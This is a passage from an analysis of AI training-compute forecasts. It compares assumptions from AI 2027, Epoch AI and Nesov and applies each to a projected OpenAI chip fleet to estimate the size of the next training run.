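| AI 2027, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027 | 36 to 40% of the leader's chips, 8 to 12 months | 9.4 × 10²⁶ by September 2026 |
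| Nesov, 2026 | 6 × 10²⁷ in 2027, 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031 | 25 to 30% of a developer's power, three months | About 3.1-fold a year to 2031 |
| Nesov, December 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next large run | 16-bit arithmetic, fewer chips or less time | 1.6 times Astra |

The three most recent forecasters differ much less about hardware than about how a developer will use it. The following estimates apply their assumptions about use to the same fleet, the 5.2 million H100e that OpenAI may have at the end of 2026, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's upper case assumes that a company uses 80% of its chips for nine months, which gives a training run of 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. AI 2027 assumes 40% for eight months, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁸, and Nesov assumes 30% for three months, which gives 4.9 × 10²⁷. If OpenAI used the same share for the same time as it probably did for Astra, about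 15% of its chips for 109 days, the run would be 2.8 × 10²⁷.

The highest of these figures is 14 times the lowest, although they are all for the same fleet. If OpenAI's fleet tripled every year, it would take nearly two and a half years to grow 14-fold. Astra's successor will be the next test. If it uses the 400,000 chips that Jensen Huang mentioned, it will occupy about a fifth of that fleet, which is closer to Astra's share than to the 40% in AI 2027.
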